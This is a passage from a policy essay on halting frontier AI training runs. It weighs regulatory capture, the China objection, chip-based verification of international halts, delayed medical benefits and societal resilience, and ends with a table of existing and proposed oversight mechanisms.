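Licensing also raises the strongest fears that incumbents will capture the rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. A company with revenue of $20 billion could easily absorb compliance costs of $20 million a year, but the same costs would ruin a company with revenue of $30 million. Big companies also have the staff to help write the rules and the money to hire former regulators.

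Legislators can exempt small firms, as California did by applying most of SB 53 only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That protects competition, but a small company could still build something dangerous, particularly as training gets cheaper. An exemption based on the size of the training run would match the danger better than one based on revenue. Even if the suspicion about motives is correct, it doesn't settle whether a rule is good, since airlines with good safety records also gain when regulators ground careless competitors.

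### Halts that cover more than one country

The most common objection to any American power to halt a training run is that a developer in another country could carry on. People who raise it usually have China in mind. Amodei shares part of this concern, and gives the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason for rejecting a general pause. He wants to slow down at home, keep advanced chips from China and negotiate with its government at the same time. Parekh points out that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips, has been on the other side of the argument about China all year.

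A six-week halt would give up little of a lead measured in months, but a year-long halt could give up all of it. A halt to fix security may protect the lead, because a foreign government could catch up by stealing the weights of the best American model. For longer halts, the objection about losing ground is strong, and only an agreement that China also keeps would fully answer it.

Such an agreement would need verification. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. The convention had no inspectors who could have discovered it.

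Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check AI training. Each advanced chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat small parts of the recorded training to see whether they got the same fingerprints. If a secret run had used 10% of the chips, checking 44 chips would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁴⁴).

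Inspectors can check only the chips they know about, so governments would have to track chips from the factory onward. This is feasible because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Tracking would miss smuggled chips and those sold before it began.

A complete halt to training might be easier to verify than a limit on it, because inspectors would only need to confirm that no training was happening. But the chips used for training also run models for customers, and reinforcement learning looks a lot like ordinary use, since the model spends most of its time producing output. A country that wanted to keep its chatbots running during a halt would have to let inspectors see what its data centres were doing.

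Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one of the strictest versions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent. The low limits leave a margin in case training methods improve, but inspectors would have to watch thousands of universities and ordinary businesses.

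No government has proposed anything like this. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn what the other fears, but it can't be used to stop a project.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's scenario for 2040 puts an international agreement first. Domestic law would make an agreement easier to offer, because China has little reason to rely on an American promise to halt training while no American official has clear authority to carry it out.

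### Delayed benefits and the case for resilience

People can argue that halts are harmful without mentioning China. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die because of a delay, and they certainly exist, unlike the victims of a hypothetical disaster. A regulator will rarely hear from these patients. The regulator may also lack the knowledge to decide well, an old problem that Amodei acknowledges.

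A short halt would probably delay new medicines by relatively little. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Two extra months would add about 2% to that, and he thinks governments could save far more time by reforming drug approval. A long or repeated halt would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They call societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

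The argument is strongest where dangerous abilities spread quickly. Halting one company's model does nothing about a similar model that anybody can download a few months later. Fixing software flaws protects a hospital whichever model an attacker uses, and checking orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for anyone to build a virus. These measures need no agreement with China, create no new power to stop a company's work, and remain useful if the fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

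Resilience takes time to build, and a halt can provide that time. For instance, the partners who had Mythos Preview before the public did could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Resilience also can't help much with a disaster from which society doesn't recover, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. People who think that kind of disaster is very unlikely should spend most of the available money and political effort on resilience, but those who take it seriously will also want the power to halt training in place before anyone needs it.

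| Mechanism | Who decides | What it can stop | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Directors | Training, internal use or release | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members of the nonprofit's committee | Release | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, through the directors they elect | Nothing directly | Yes |
| OpenAI's Control Room | OpenAI staff | Output of research models, including in training | Yes |
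| EU AI Act | European Commission | Sale in the EU | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under its own policy; the attorney general can seek fines | Nothing directly | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Nothing directly | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Board committees | Whatever the board chooses | Yes, but voluntary |
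| Export-control order | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' access, and in practice public release | Yes, first used this way in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed auditors and a federal office | Unclear | Draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Operation of a dangerous system | Bill |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Draft |
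| Amodei's November outline | Not settled | Training or deployment past set levels without matching safety | Proposal |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | A court in San Francisco | Further development of the most advanced models | Pending |
| Licences for large training runs | A national regulator | Training, before it starts | No |
| Verified international halt | Governments, with inspectors | Training in every country that joins | No |
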